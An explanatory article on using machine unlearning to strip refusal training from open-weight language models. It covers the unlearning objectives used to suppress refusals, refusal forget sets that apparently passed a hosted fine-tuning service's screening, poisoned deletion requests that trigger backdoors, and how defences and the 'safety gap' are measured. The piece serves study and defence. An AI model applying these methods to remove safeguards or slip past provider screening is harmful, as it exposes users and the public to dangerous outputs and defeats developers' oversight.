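# Unlearning used as an attack on open-weight language models: removing safety training, disrupting later fine-tuning, and the defences

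## Open weights, safety training and machine unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen data or behaviour. Researchers developed it for benign purposes, such as removing private records, copyrighted text, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The same methods can also remove the training that makes a language model refuse dangerous requests. Adversarial unlearning is unlearning aimed at something that keeps a model safe. It is a particular worry for open-weight models because anyone can download, run and alter their parameters, so an attacker needs nobody's permission to run the procedure.

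### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple, connected computing units. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The model learns most of its core knowledge at this stage, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and that knowledge is hard to remove later.

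A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not reliably good at anything else. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because exam papers on the internet list one question after another. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer.

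Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. In practice, developers combine it with instruction tuning. For example, refusals make up about 10% of the instruction-tuning data in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which describes this as standard practice. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) called this kind of refusal training developers' primary safeguard against malicious use.

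Because safety training comes after pretraining, it mostly changes how a model responds to requests for dangerous knowledge and leaves much of that knowledge in place. An attacker who removes the refusals therefore may not have to teach the model anything.

### What a download allows

A company that hosts its own model can filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for misuse, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes,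 the correction helps only where downstream developers adopt it.

Filters that a developer ships with the weights offer little protection either, since the person running the model can switch them off. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which anyone who downloads them can also change.

The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on additional data. Most fine-tuning is harmless and useful. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a hospital that wants help with medical notes, or a group working in a minority language, will adapt someone else's weights instead. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same process to make a model comply with harmful requests.

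The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on commonly used datasets can also erode safety training as a side effect, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

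Researchers have responded with fine-tuning defences, which are training or design choices made before release and meant to keep a model safe under harmful fine-tuning. They judge these defences by tamper resistance, the amount of effort needed to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights the attacker holds. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them difficult.

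How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts these models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. It also lists benefits of openness, including easier safety research and a wider distribution of power. Much of the research on attacks and defences depends on access to model weights.

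### Two meanings of "base model"

The literature uses "base model" in two ways, and confusing them leads to misreading some experiments. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a pretrained model that has had no instruction tuning or safety training. Other researchers use it for whatever model their own experiment starts from. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025), for example, uses Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct as its base models, partly because their developer had already safety-tuned them thoroughly. The broader sense is more convenient here, so "base model" means the model from which further training starts, and "pretrained-only model" means one with no instruction or safety training.

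An attacker can use unlearning to remove refusals only if the model has them. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, whereas a pretrained-only model has traditionally had few refusals because nobody has yet trained it to decline anything.

That generalisation has weakened, however. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three pretrained-only models. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that modern pretraining data already contains safety-oriented examples or has been filtered for safety. Further training raised the refusal rate of all three, though Qwen's could rise by at most 2.5 percentage points.

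Some developers now build protection into pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, a standard pretrained-only model continued unsafe prompts with unsafe text 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model pretrained with safety in mind. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models on reflections about safety during pretraining, and the success rate of attacks fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in the best variant. The two papers used different tests, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods, but in both cases the protection was present before any supervised fine-tuning.

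A different approach is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. Unlearning a refusal does not give such a model facts it never learned. Adversarial unlearning is therefore much less useful against it than against a safety-trained model or a pretrained-only model that has learned some protective behaviour.

### From deleting data to deleting knowledge

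Unlearning began as a way to honour deletion requests. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) named the process and gave three reasons for it: privacy, security and usability. The security reason is that an attacker may have slipped misleading examples into the training data of a malware detector, for instance, and their influence has to be removed before anyone can trust the detector again. The usability example came from Cao and Yang's own laboratory, where a colleague lent a laptop to a friend who searched for a television quiz show. The colleague's phone kept delivering news about the show even after the colleague deleted the search record.

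As the quiz show illustrates, deleting a record from a database does not delete its effect on a model that has already trained on it. This problem became pressing because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to be forgotten, which lets people require companies to erase their personal data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that a record's effect cannot simply be reversed, because nobody has an efficient way to measure what one example did to the weights, and every later update builds on the earlier ones.

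Bourtoule and colleagues also set a strict standard for success. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models, and they therefore compare distributions of models. If a company trains a model with a person's data and then unlearns that data, the possible resulting models and their probabilities must be the same as if the company had trained without the data from the start.

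Retraining from scratch meets this standard but takes a great deal of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount by splitting the training data into separate portions, training one model on each and combining their predictions, so that a deletion request meant retraining only one of the models. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple task and 1.36 times as fast on a harder image-recognition task.

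The scheme requires planning before training begins, and it does not transfer easily to a language model that has already been trained on trillions of words. For such models, researchers mostly settle for an approximation, training the finished model a little further in a way designed to suppress the unwanted material. This is a form of fine-tuning, so anyone equipped to fine-tune an open-weight model can usually unlearn from it as well.

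The procedure needs a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a harmless test. GPT-4 invented 200 authors, including their birthplaces, parents' professions and book titles, and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Since none of these people exists, a model can only know about them from being trained on those 4,000 pairs. After this training, the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. In the smallest version, the forget set contains 40 pairs and the retain set contains the remaining 3,960.

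The retain set is needed because a model could pass a test of forgetting by being too damaged to answer questions about anyone. Maini and colleagues therefore also asked about real authors and general facts, to check the model's utility, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks. None of the four basic methods they tried worked well, because the knowledge was too entangled for a method to act on the forget set without affecting the retain set. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses the same invented authors to compare unlearning methods.

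Around the same time, researchers began using unlearning for a second purpose, removing dangerous knowledge from models. Li and colleagues noted that hostile prompts can get past refusal training, but would yield little if the model no longer had the knowledge. They wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and proposed an unlearning method that lowered models' scores on them while mostly preserving general ability. They aimed the proposal mainly at companies that keep their weights private.

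*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) used attacks to recover most of the supposedly unlearned capabilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) distinguishes removing data from controlling capabilities. A person's records can be identified and listed, whereas a capability is spread through the model and may re-emerge from harmless parts. Many methods seem to mask capabilities more than they erase them.

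### When the target is a safeguard

Barez and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as making a system forget "specific knowledge or behaviors" shown in a collection of examples. Refusing harmful requests is also a behaviour that models learn from examples, so an attacker can use unlearning to try to remove it.

An unlearning method takes a model, a forget set and a retain set, and outputs altered weights. It does not test whether the contents of the forget set are harmful or protective. A method that makes a model forget some biographies of invented authors will also make it lose some of its tendency to refuse if the forget set targets refusals instead. Whoever fills the two sets decides what to remove, and anyone can do this with an open-weight model.

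In the 2025 paper *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues used unlearning to compromise the safety of two open-weight models, LLaMA and Phi. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* shows that a manipulated request to forget can also quietly make a model less useful to ordinary users.

The attacker also has an easier standard to meet than the defender. A defender who tries to remove weapons knowledge from a model has failed if anyone can recover it. An attacker removing refusals only needs the model to comply when asked, even if traces of the safety training remain in the weights.

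An attacker could use unlearning to remove safeguards or to disrupt later fine-tuning. The safeguards include refusals and any fine-tuning defence that the developer installed before release. To disrupt fine-tuning, the attacker would alter a model and pass it on so that the next user's training goes wrong, including training meant to make the model safe. The evidence is much stronger for removing safeguards, since researchers have removed refusals by unlearning and measured the result. For disruption, Barez and colleagues say only that models put through repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining "may develop resistance to future modification attempts". This is a conjecture about a side effect, and they do not demonstrate an attack.

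## Who can attack, with what access and for what purpose

What an attacker can do with unlearning depends mainly on access. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) group fine-tuning attackers by what they can access: the training data, the weights, a provider's fine-tuning service, or a platform for sharing adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users add to a model. For unlearning, three settings cover most of the possibilities. The attacker may hold the weights, be a customer of a provider that keeps its weights private, or supply an altered model for others to download.

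### A person who holds the weights

This attacker has downloaded an open-weight model and wants a version that answers harmful requests but is otherwise as capable as before. The attacker needs some computing power and enough skill to run training. They can choose any forget set and training objective, inspect the model's internals, test the result, and start again from a clean copy if an attempt fails, without anyone else seeing the failure.

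The original model stays the same for everyone else, so the harm falls on the people the attacker uses the altered copy against. That harm can spread much further if the attacker publishes the copy.

The developer can defend the model only before it is downloaded, by filtering the training data, making the model resistant to tampering, or not releasing it at all. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged deployment, in which a developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts the safeguards before making the weights public.

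### A customer of a hosted model

Here the provider keeps the weights and runs the training, and the attacker can influence training only by submitting data. Song and colleagues define this setting for deletion requests. The attacker wants the provider's model to lose its refusals but otherwise work normally. They can send prompts and read the replies, but they cannot see the weights or the model's design, and they do not know which unlearning method or filters the provider uses. They know what kinds of request a provider has reason to grant, such as removing private information, fake news or copyrighted text.

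If the provider serves the unlearned model to everyone, people who had no part in the attack can also get harmful answers. Song and colleagues consider two kinds of provider. One carries out every deletion request without inspecting it. They treat this as the worst case, but a plausible one for a company running a private model for trusted staff. The other first checks each request with automated classifiers. Both are assumptions, since providers disclose little about how they handle unlearning requests.

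A customer of a fine-tuning service has similar access but usually gets a separate fine-tuned copy, so an attack does not affect the models other customers use. The harm is then closer to that of an altered open-weight model, except that the provider hosts the copy and can filter its outputs or shut it down.

Providers have the widest choice of defences. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) groups them by timing. A provider can reject suspicious requests before unlearning, monitor the model during it and stop if something looks wrong, and restore an earlier version afterwards. It could also repeat the safety training, but Song and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, while deletion requests are urgent because a delay may keep exposing someone's private data. An attacker can exploit the time between the unlearning and the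 next round of safety training.

### A supplier of altered models

A supplier changes a model or an adapter and offers it to others to build on. The supplier may want to spread a model that does not refuse requests, hide a behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, or make later safety training fail. They have full access to the weights but no control over what happens after the download, so they have to guess how other developers will train the model. The change has to survive that training, a property Li and colleagues call persistence.

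The victims are the developers who adopt the model and the people who use their products. Unlike someone who strips the refusals from their own copy, they did not choose an unsafe model. Developers can defend against the attack by downloading from the original developer, testing a model before building on it, and adding their own safety training and filters. Tracing the attacker is harder. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions.

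### Earlier attacks on classifiers

The first attacks through deletion requests did not target refusals. From 2021 to 2024, researchers developed them mostly on classifiers, models that sort inputs such as images into categories. This work is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed what a hostile deletion request can do and why such requests are hard to screen.

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) attacks the speed of unlearning. Its target is a method that makes a quick, approximate correction for each deletion and tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error. The method guarantees a relaxed version of the standard that Bourtoule and colleagues set, in which any group of possible models may be at most e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the reverse, apart from a small allowance δ. When the error bound passes a threshold that depends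 on ε and δ, the provider has to retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a quick correction.

An attacker who contributed slightly altered training examples and later asked for their deletion could force that retraining much sooner. For a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, the number of deletions between retrainings fell from 132 to about 8. Across four datasets, the reduction ranged from 67% to 94%. The altered examples barely affected the model's accuracy, so a provider that monitored only accuracy would have had no warning.

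Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) used deletion to cause errors. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker plants some training examples that teach the model a specific mistake and others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the provider to delete the cancelling examples. Di and colleagues imagine an attacker using this to make a social media platform's image filter pass a damaging picture of a politician as safe just before an election. The attack works even when the provider retrains from scratch on the remaining data, so perfect unlearning does not prevent it. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) used a similar two-stage plan to activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger.

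These attacks all depended on planting data before training. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) described an attack that did not. The attacker had contributed ordinary data and could not see inside the model, but asked the service to delete altered versions of that data. The service then removed more information from the model than it should have, which Hu and colleagues call over-unlearning, and the model became less accurate for everyone.

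The most severe damage came from requests to delete data that had never been in the training set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, used forget sets of 10 to 100 images. With full access to the model, they cut accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories where random guessing would score 10%, and to 0.4% on the much larger ImageNet collection. When the attacker could only query the model, accuracy fell to 8.5% and 1.3% respectively. They searched for the most damaging attack settings, so these results are not typical.

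One defence is to check whether the data in a request were ever in the training set. Liu and colleagues explain that this fails against prepared attacks such as *Hidden Poison* because the attacker did contribute the data. The check should work better against requests to unlearn data the model never saw, but Huang and colleagues tried six verification schemes on forged requests that closely resembled real training images, and none could filter them out without badly impairing the handling of legitimate requests.

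*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* applied this kind of sabotage to language models, again to make the model less useful. Song and colleagues instead removed the model's refusals while keeping it useful. This damage is harder to notice than an image classifier's accuracy falling to 4%, because a language model without refusals seems normal until someone makes a harmful request.

### What unlearning adds to harmful fine-tuning

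There is a strong argument that unlearning adds little for an attacker who holds the weights. Harmful fine-tuning already removes refusals with few resources, and so many people have published models without safeguards that the attacker may not need to train anything. Unlearning would matter only if it needed fewer resources than harmful fine-tuning, did less damage to the model's utility, or defeated a defence that harmful fine-tuning cannot.

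The possibility that an attacker could defeat a defence deserves the most attention. A defence that resists training towards harmful answers might not resist training away from refusals, since the two change the model in different ways. Each defence needs to be tested experimentally because the results may differ.

When a provider controls the training, it can search submitted data for harmful answers, but a forget set made of refusals contains none and, if anything, looks like examples of good behaviour.

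Song and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. The service's checks rejected all three kinds of harmful fine-tuning the researchers tried. Ordinary benign fine-tuning passed the checks but hardly changed the model's behaviour. Forget sets made of refusals also passed, and the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response rose from 7.7% to as much as 17.0%.

Unlearning had some effect where harmful fine-tuning could not even start, but the altered model still gave no unsafe response to 83% of the requests. Song and colleagues think this is mainly because OpenAI also filters the running model, and partly because customers can adjust only a few training settings. They reported the weakness to OpenAI. Their test covered one company's checks on one model, so it can't show what other providers would accept, or what OpenAI would accept now.

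Attacks other than unlearning may also use harmless-looking data. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a small set of benign examples designed to interfere with how a model completes a refusal. They call the result "refusal unlearning", although the procedure is fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also found that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

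These findings suggest that unlearning is less distinctive, and screening less effective, than they might seem. A provider that screens only for harmful content will miss some attacks, whether or not the training method is called unlearning. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so a forget set made of refusals may evade screening only until providers start looking for them.

### How researchers measure success

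The most common measure is the harmfulness score, the share of harmful test requests that get a response judged unsafe. Song and colleagues used two sets of requests, of 300 and 4,948, and had an automated classifier judge the responses.

Results often appear as multiples of the starting score, which can mislead when that score is close to zero. After one unlearning method, Phi's harmfulness score was about 77% on both sets of requests. This was 193.5 times the original score of 0.4% on the larger set, but only about 15 times the original 5.0% on the smaller set. The final percentages are a better guide to how the model behaves.

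The classifier that judges responses can also be wrong. After one unlearning method, models answered harmful requests with a single word repeated over and over, and the classifier marked an example of this as unsafe. Song and colleagues excluded such cases from their comparisons. A harmfulness score shows how often a model complies, but even a fluent response correctly labelled unsafe may contain false information, so the score doesn't measure how useful the answers would be.

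Utility measures how well the model's other abilities survive the attack. Song and colleagues calculated it by averaging scores for general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. An attacker who holds the weights wants high utility because a damaged model is less useful. For a customer attacking a shared model, high utility also helps to avoid detection.

One kind of test is not enough to establish utility. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after their safeguards were removed. Some of the altered models did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but their written answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower. Others showed almost no loss on either test.

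The effort an attack requires, including computation, data, skill and failed attempts, matters most for judging tamper resistance. That effort is currently low. Dombrowski and colleagues had only eight specialised chips available for their study, which included a model with 405 billion parameters. If a defence multiplied the effort by ten, an attack would still require far less than building a comparable model.

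### The safety gap and model size

A model that complies with every request is not very dangerous if it lacks dangerous knowledge. To account for both compliance and knowledge, Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them.

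Measuring this directly would require a set of realistic weapons questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The researchers measure accuracy on the WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They score the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so they can test even a model that would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. For biology, they used 283 such requests.

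Suppose a model has 85% accuracy and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If its compliance rises to 95%, its effective dangerous capability rises to about 0.81, so the safety gap is about 0.77. A model with 55% accuracy and the same change in compliance would have a gap of about 0.50.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose with size, from around 55% to around 85%. With safeguards in place, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied considerably more often. Without safeguards, compliance was as high as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed.

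Effective dangerous capability was therefore below 0.05 for most of the intact models, whatever their size, but increased with size once the safeguards were removed. The gap between intact and modified models also widened with size across five Qwen-2.5 models, which had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Someone who tested only the intact models would conclude that the larger ones were about as safe as the smaller ones. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell in July 2025, Meta and Alibaba had tested their open-weight models only with the safeguards intact, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluations at all.

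The estimate has several weaknesses. A fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score about 0.25 by guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions. The WMDP questions are also harmless, and a model that can answer them may do worse on the dangerous questions they stand in for. The method would then overstate the danger. Finally, all the models had ordinary safety training, so the results do not show how wide the gap would be for a model with strong tamper resistance.

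Size is probably a proxy for knowledge here. Almost all the intact models refused, and compliance could not exceed 100% once the safeguards were removed, so much of the difference between small and large models comes from accuracy. If newer small models have as much knowledge as older large ones, their safety gaps could be just as wide.

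## How unlearning objectives work when the target is refusal

Removing a model's refusals by unlearning requires a training objective, which is the quantity that training minimizes. Song and colleagues used gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and task-vector subtraction. These four methods differ in how strongly they train the model against refusing, when that pressure weakens, and whether they specify a response to replace the refusal.

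### The common form

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In this section, p(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives response y to prompt x, and p₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1.

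Ordinary training lowers a loss of −log p(y|x). This is 0 when the model is certain to give response y, and it grows as y becomes less likely. Most unlearning methods combine two losses, as Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, set out:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is computed on the forget set, F, and the retain loss on the retain set, R. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the retain loss. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss averaged over R, which keeps the responses in R likely. Some methods instead penalise any drift from the original model's probabilities on the retain prompts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

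### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its forget loss as

L = average over F of log p(y|x)

Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training loss, so each update makes the responses in the forget set less likely. Training on those responses originally made them more likely, and reversing the process is meant to roughly undo that.

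Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, has no natural end. In ordinary training, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it fades as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent applies a push of the same size in the opposite direction, so the push grows as the token becomes less likely. It is 0.02 when p is 0.98 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it stays close to 1 as p falls further. The loss has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches 0. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplicity Prevails* that nothing in the method controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

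Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget some of the fictional authors in TOFU. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while utility fell rapidly to zero and the model began to write gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can avoid it, but the right moment to stop varied from case to case, and they could find no pattern.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model correctly named the professions of an invented author's parents. After gradient ascent, it answered the same question by repeating the word "always". This answer scored 0.00, which is nominally perfect, on three standard measures of forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model's perplexity reached the order of 10^71. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability a model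 gives each token of a text, so a perplexity of 10 means an average probability of about one in ten.

A model can keep a behaviour even when its loss on the forget set is high. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) used gradient ascent to stop a model giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss had passed 60 but the model was still giving harmful replies, probably because the loss covered only the replies in the forget set. After about 1,000 batches, it answered the harmful prompts with blank space. In a failed run of the same length, it wrote nonsense in reply to ordinary questions too.

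Adding a retain loss helps, but Li and colleagues note that the gradient-ascent term tends to dominate the updates. This would be expected from the formulas, because the forget loss can always fall further, whereas the retain loss cannot fall below zero.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO makes the push fade as forgetting proceeds. It compares the current model with the original one through the ratio

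r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

At the start r is 1, and it falls as the model forgets. The forget loss is

L = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that sets how quickly the push fades. This loss cannot go below zero. Working out the update shows that NPO takes gradient ascent's update for each example and multiplies it by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Suppose the forget set contains a question about a library's hours and the reply "The library opens at nine", and β is 0.1. Before any unlearning, r is 1, so the NPO weight w is 1, which is the weight gradient ascent uses throughout. Once the reply is a hundredth as likely as it was, r^β is about 0.63 and w is about 0.77. When r has fallen to 10^−10, r^β is 0.1 and w is about 0.18.

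A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a ten-token reply reaches a ratio of 10^−10 when each token becomes ten times less likely. That makes the ratio less extreme than it looks. The damping at β = 0.1 is fairly gentle compared with β = 1, where the weight would fall to about 0.02 by r = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every value of r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

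Zhang and colleagues proved how much difference this makes in a simple two-class model. The distance from the starting weights grew in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so each further unit of distance took several times as many steps as the one before. Experiments on language models, which are far more complicated, were consistent with this result. When the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that forgot meaningfully while keeping most of the model's utility.

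NPO still gives every example a weight of 1 at the start, so there is little damping early on, when r has barely moved. *Simplicity Prevails* attributes this to NPO's reliance on the original model, which also allocates effort poorly across replies. For example, one reply's probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.009 and another's from 0.001 to 0.00001. Both have r = 0.01 and get the same weight, although the first is still 900 times as likely as the second. The paper's alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and adjusts for response length, as *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also describes.

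NPO can also suppress a sentence without removing the fact it states. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model originally replied that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The standard measures had improved a great deal, with the average probability of the original answers falling from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still stated the fact. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, in which the probability taken from one response moves to others that were already likely, often paraphrases.

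NPO can also produce broken text. Fan, Wang and colleagues used it to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered one question, posed in open-ended form, with a meaningless string repeated five times. Its utility also fell much further on tasks that required it to write than on multiple-choice tests. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO causes weaker forgetting than gradient ascent but does less damage to everything else, so NPO is better understood as slowing the collapse than as preventing it.

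### Direct preference optimization

Developers usually use DPO to teach a model which of two responses people prefer. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. Let r₊ be the ratio of current to original probability for the preferred response, and r₋ the same ratio for the dispreferred response. The loss is

L = −(1/β) × average of log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

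where β is again a positive setting and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. To use DPO for unlearning, a developer puts the unwanted response on the dispreferred side and a substitute, such as "I don't know", on the preferred side. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by deleting the r₊ term, which leaves a method with something to avoid and nothing to aim for.

The loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the dispreferred one, so it can fall without the preferred response becoming more likely. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the dispreferred response a hundredth as likely, the loss falls even though both have lost probability. That probability must have moved to other responses.

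Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training a model to prefer one response to another can make a third response more likely, and that this third response can be the opposite of what the developer wanted. They trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39 on average, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never". The effect was strongest when the model had similar internal representations of the two responses.

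Preference training with DPO can make the response a developer wants less likely. Razin and colleagues used it to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Filtering out the training pairs whose two responses were most alike largely prevented this.

DPO's other weakness in unlearning is that the model can start giving the substitute answer to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" about the forget set began to say it in answer to common-sense questions. But DPO tends to do less damage to the model's writing, because it gives the model a fluent alternative to learn. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, the original model's open-ended answers contained the correct hazardous information 70% of the time.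 DPO cut this to 24% and NPO to 2%, but the DPO model stayed close to the original at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems.

### Task-vector subtraction

The last method edits the weights directly. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, credit the idea to a 2022 paper by Ilharco and colleagues. The first step is to train a copy of the model on the forget set, which makes the unwanted responses more likely. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is the task vector:

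τ = θ_F − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the full list of the original model's weights and θ_F is the list after training on the forget set. The unlearned model is

θ_new = θ₀ − ατ

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the change. If a weight starts at 0.50 and training on the forget set moves it to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. With α = 1, the new weight is 0.47.

If the copy is trained for only one small step, subtracting the task vector is the same as taking one step of gradient ascent. With more steps, the methods differ. Gradient ascent recalculates its direction as the unwanted response becomes less likely, whereas the task vector comes from training that made the response more likely. Subtracting it relies on the assumption that reversing the weight change will reverse its effect, which is reasonable near the starting point but poor far from it. However, ordinary training slows as it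 succeeds, so the vector has a limited length, and a single subtraction can't keep pushing the weights further away as gradient ascent can.

Subtracting τ also removes some of whatever else the copy learned from the forget set, such as its subject matter, sentence length or tone. The formula has no retain loss, so only the choice of α limits this damage.

The starting model also matters. Zeng and colleagues define θ₀ as a pretrained model, whereas Song and colleagues subtracted from safety-trained models because those had refusals to remove. When Song and colleagues repeated the procedure on LLaMA with small batches of refusals, the model's utility score fell from 55.3 to 18.5 after seven rounds. Its harmfulness score jumped at the same time, but they interpret the jump as a sign that the model had collapsed.

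### When the forget set holds refusals

These formulas stay the same when the target is refusal. The prompt x becomes a harmful request and the unwanted response y becomes the model's refusal. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used the NPO loss this way in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. Their stated purpose was legitimate, since a medical chatbot, for instance, may need to cover topics that a general assistant declines to discuss.

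Training lowers the probability of refusing in those particular words. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, the total probability of other responses rises by the same amount, but the forget loss does not determine which ones become more likely. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO, unlike DPO, does not require a specified replacement answer. This suits a company deleting someone's address, since many other replies will do, but an attacker needs the model to produce a usable answer.

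Suppose a model responds to a forbidden request with its usual refusal 90% of the time, a differently worded refusal 6% of the time, an answer 3% of the time and nonsense 1% of the time. If unlearning eliminates the usual refusal and the other responses keep their relative proportions, the model will give the second refusal 60% of the time, an answer 30% of the time and nonsense 10% of the time. Measured by the forget loss, the unlearning would be a complete success, yet the model would still refuse more often than not. If the unlearning also generalised to the second refusal, the model would answer 75% of the time and write nonsense the other 25%.

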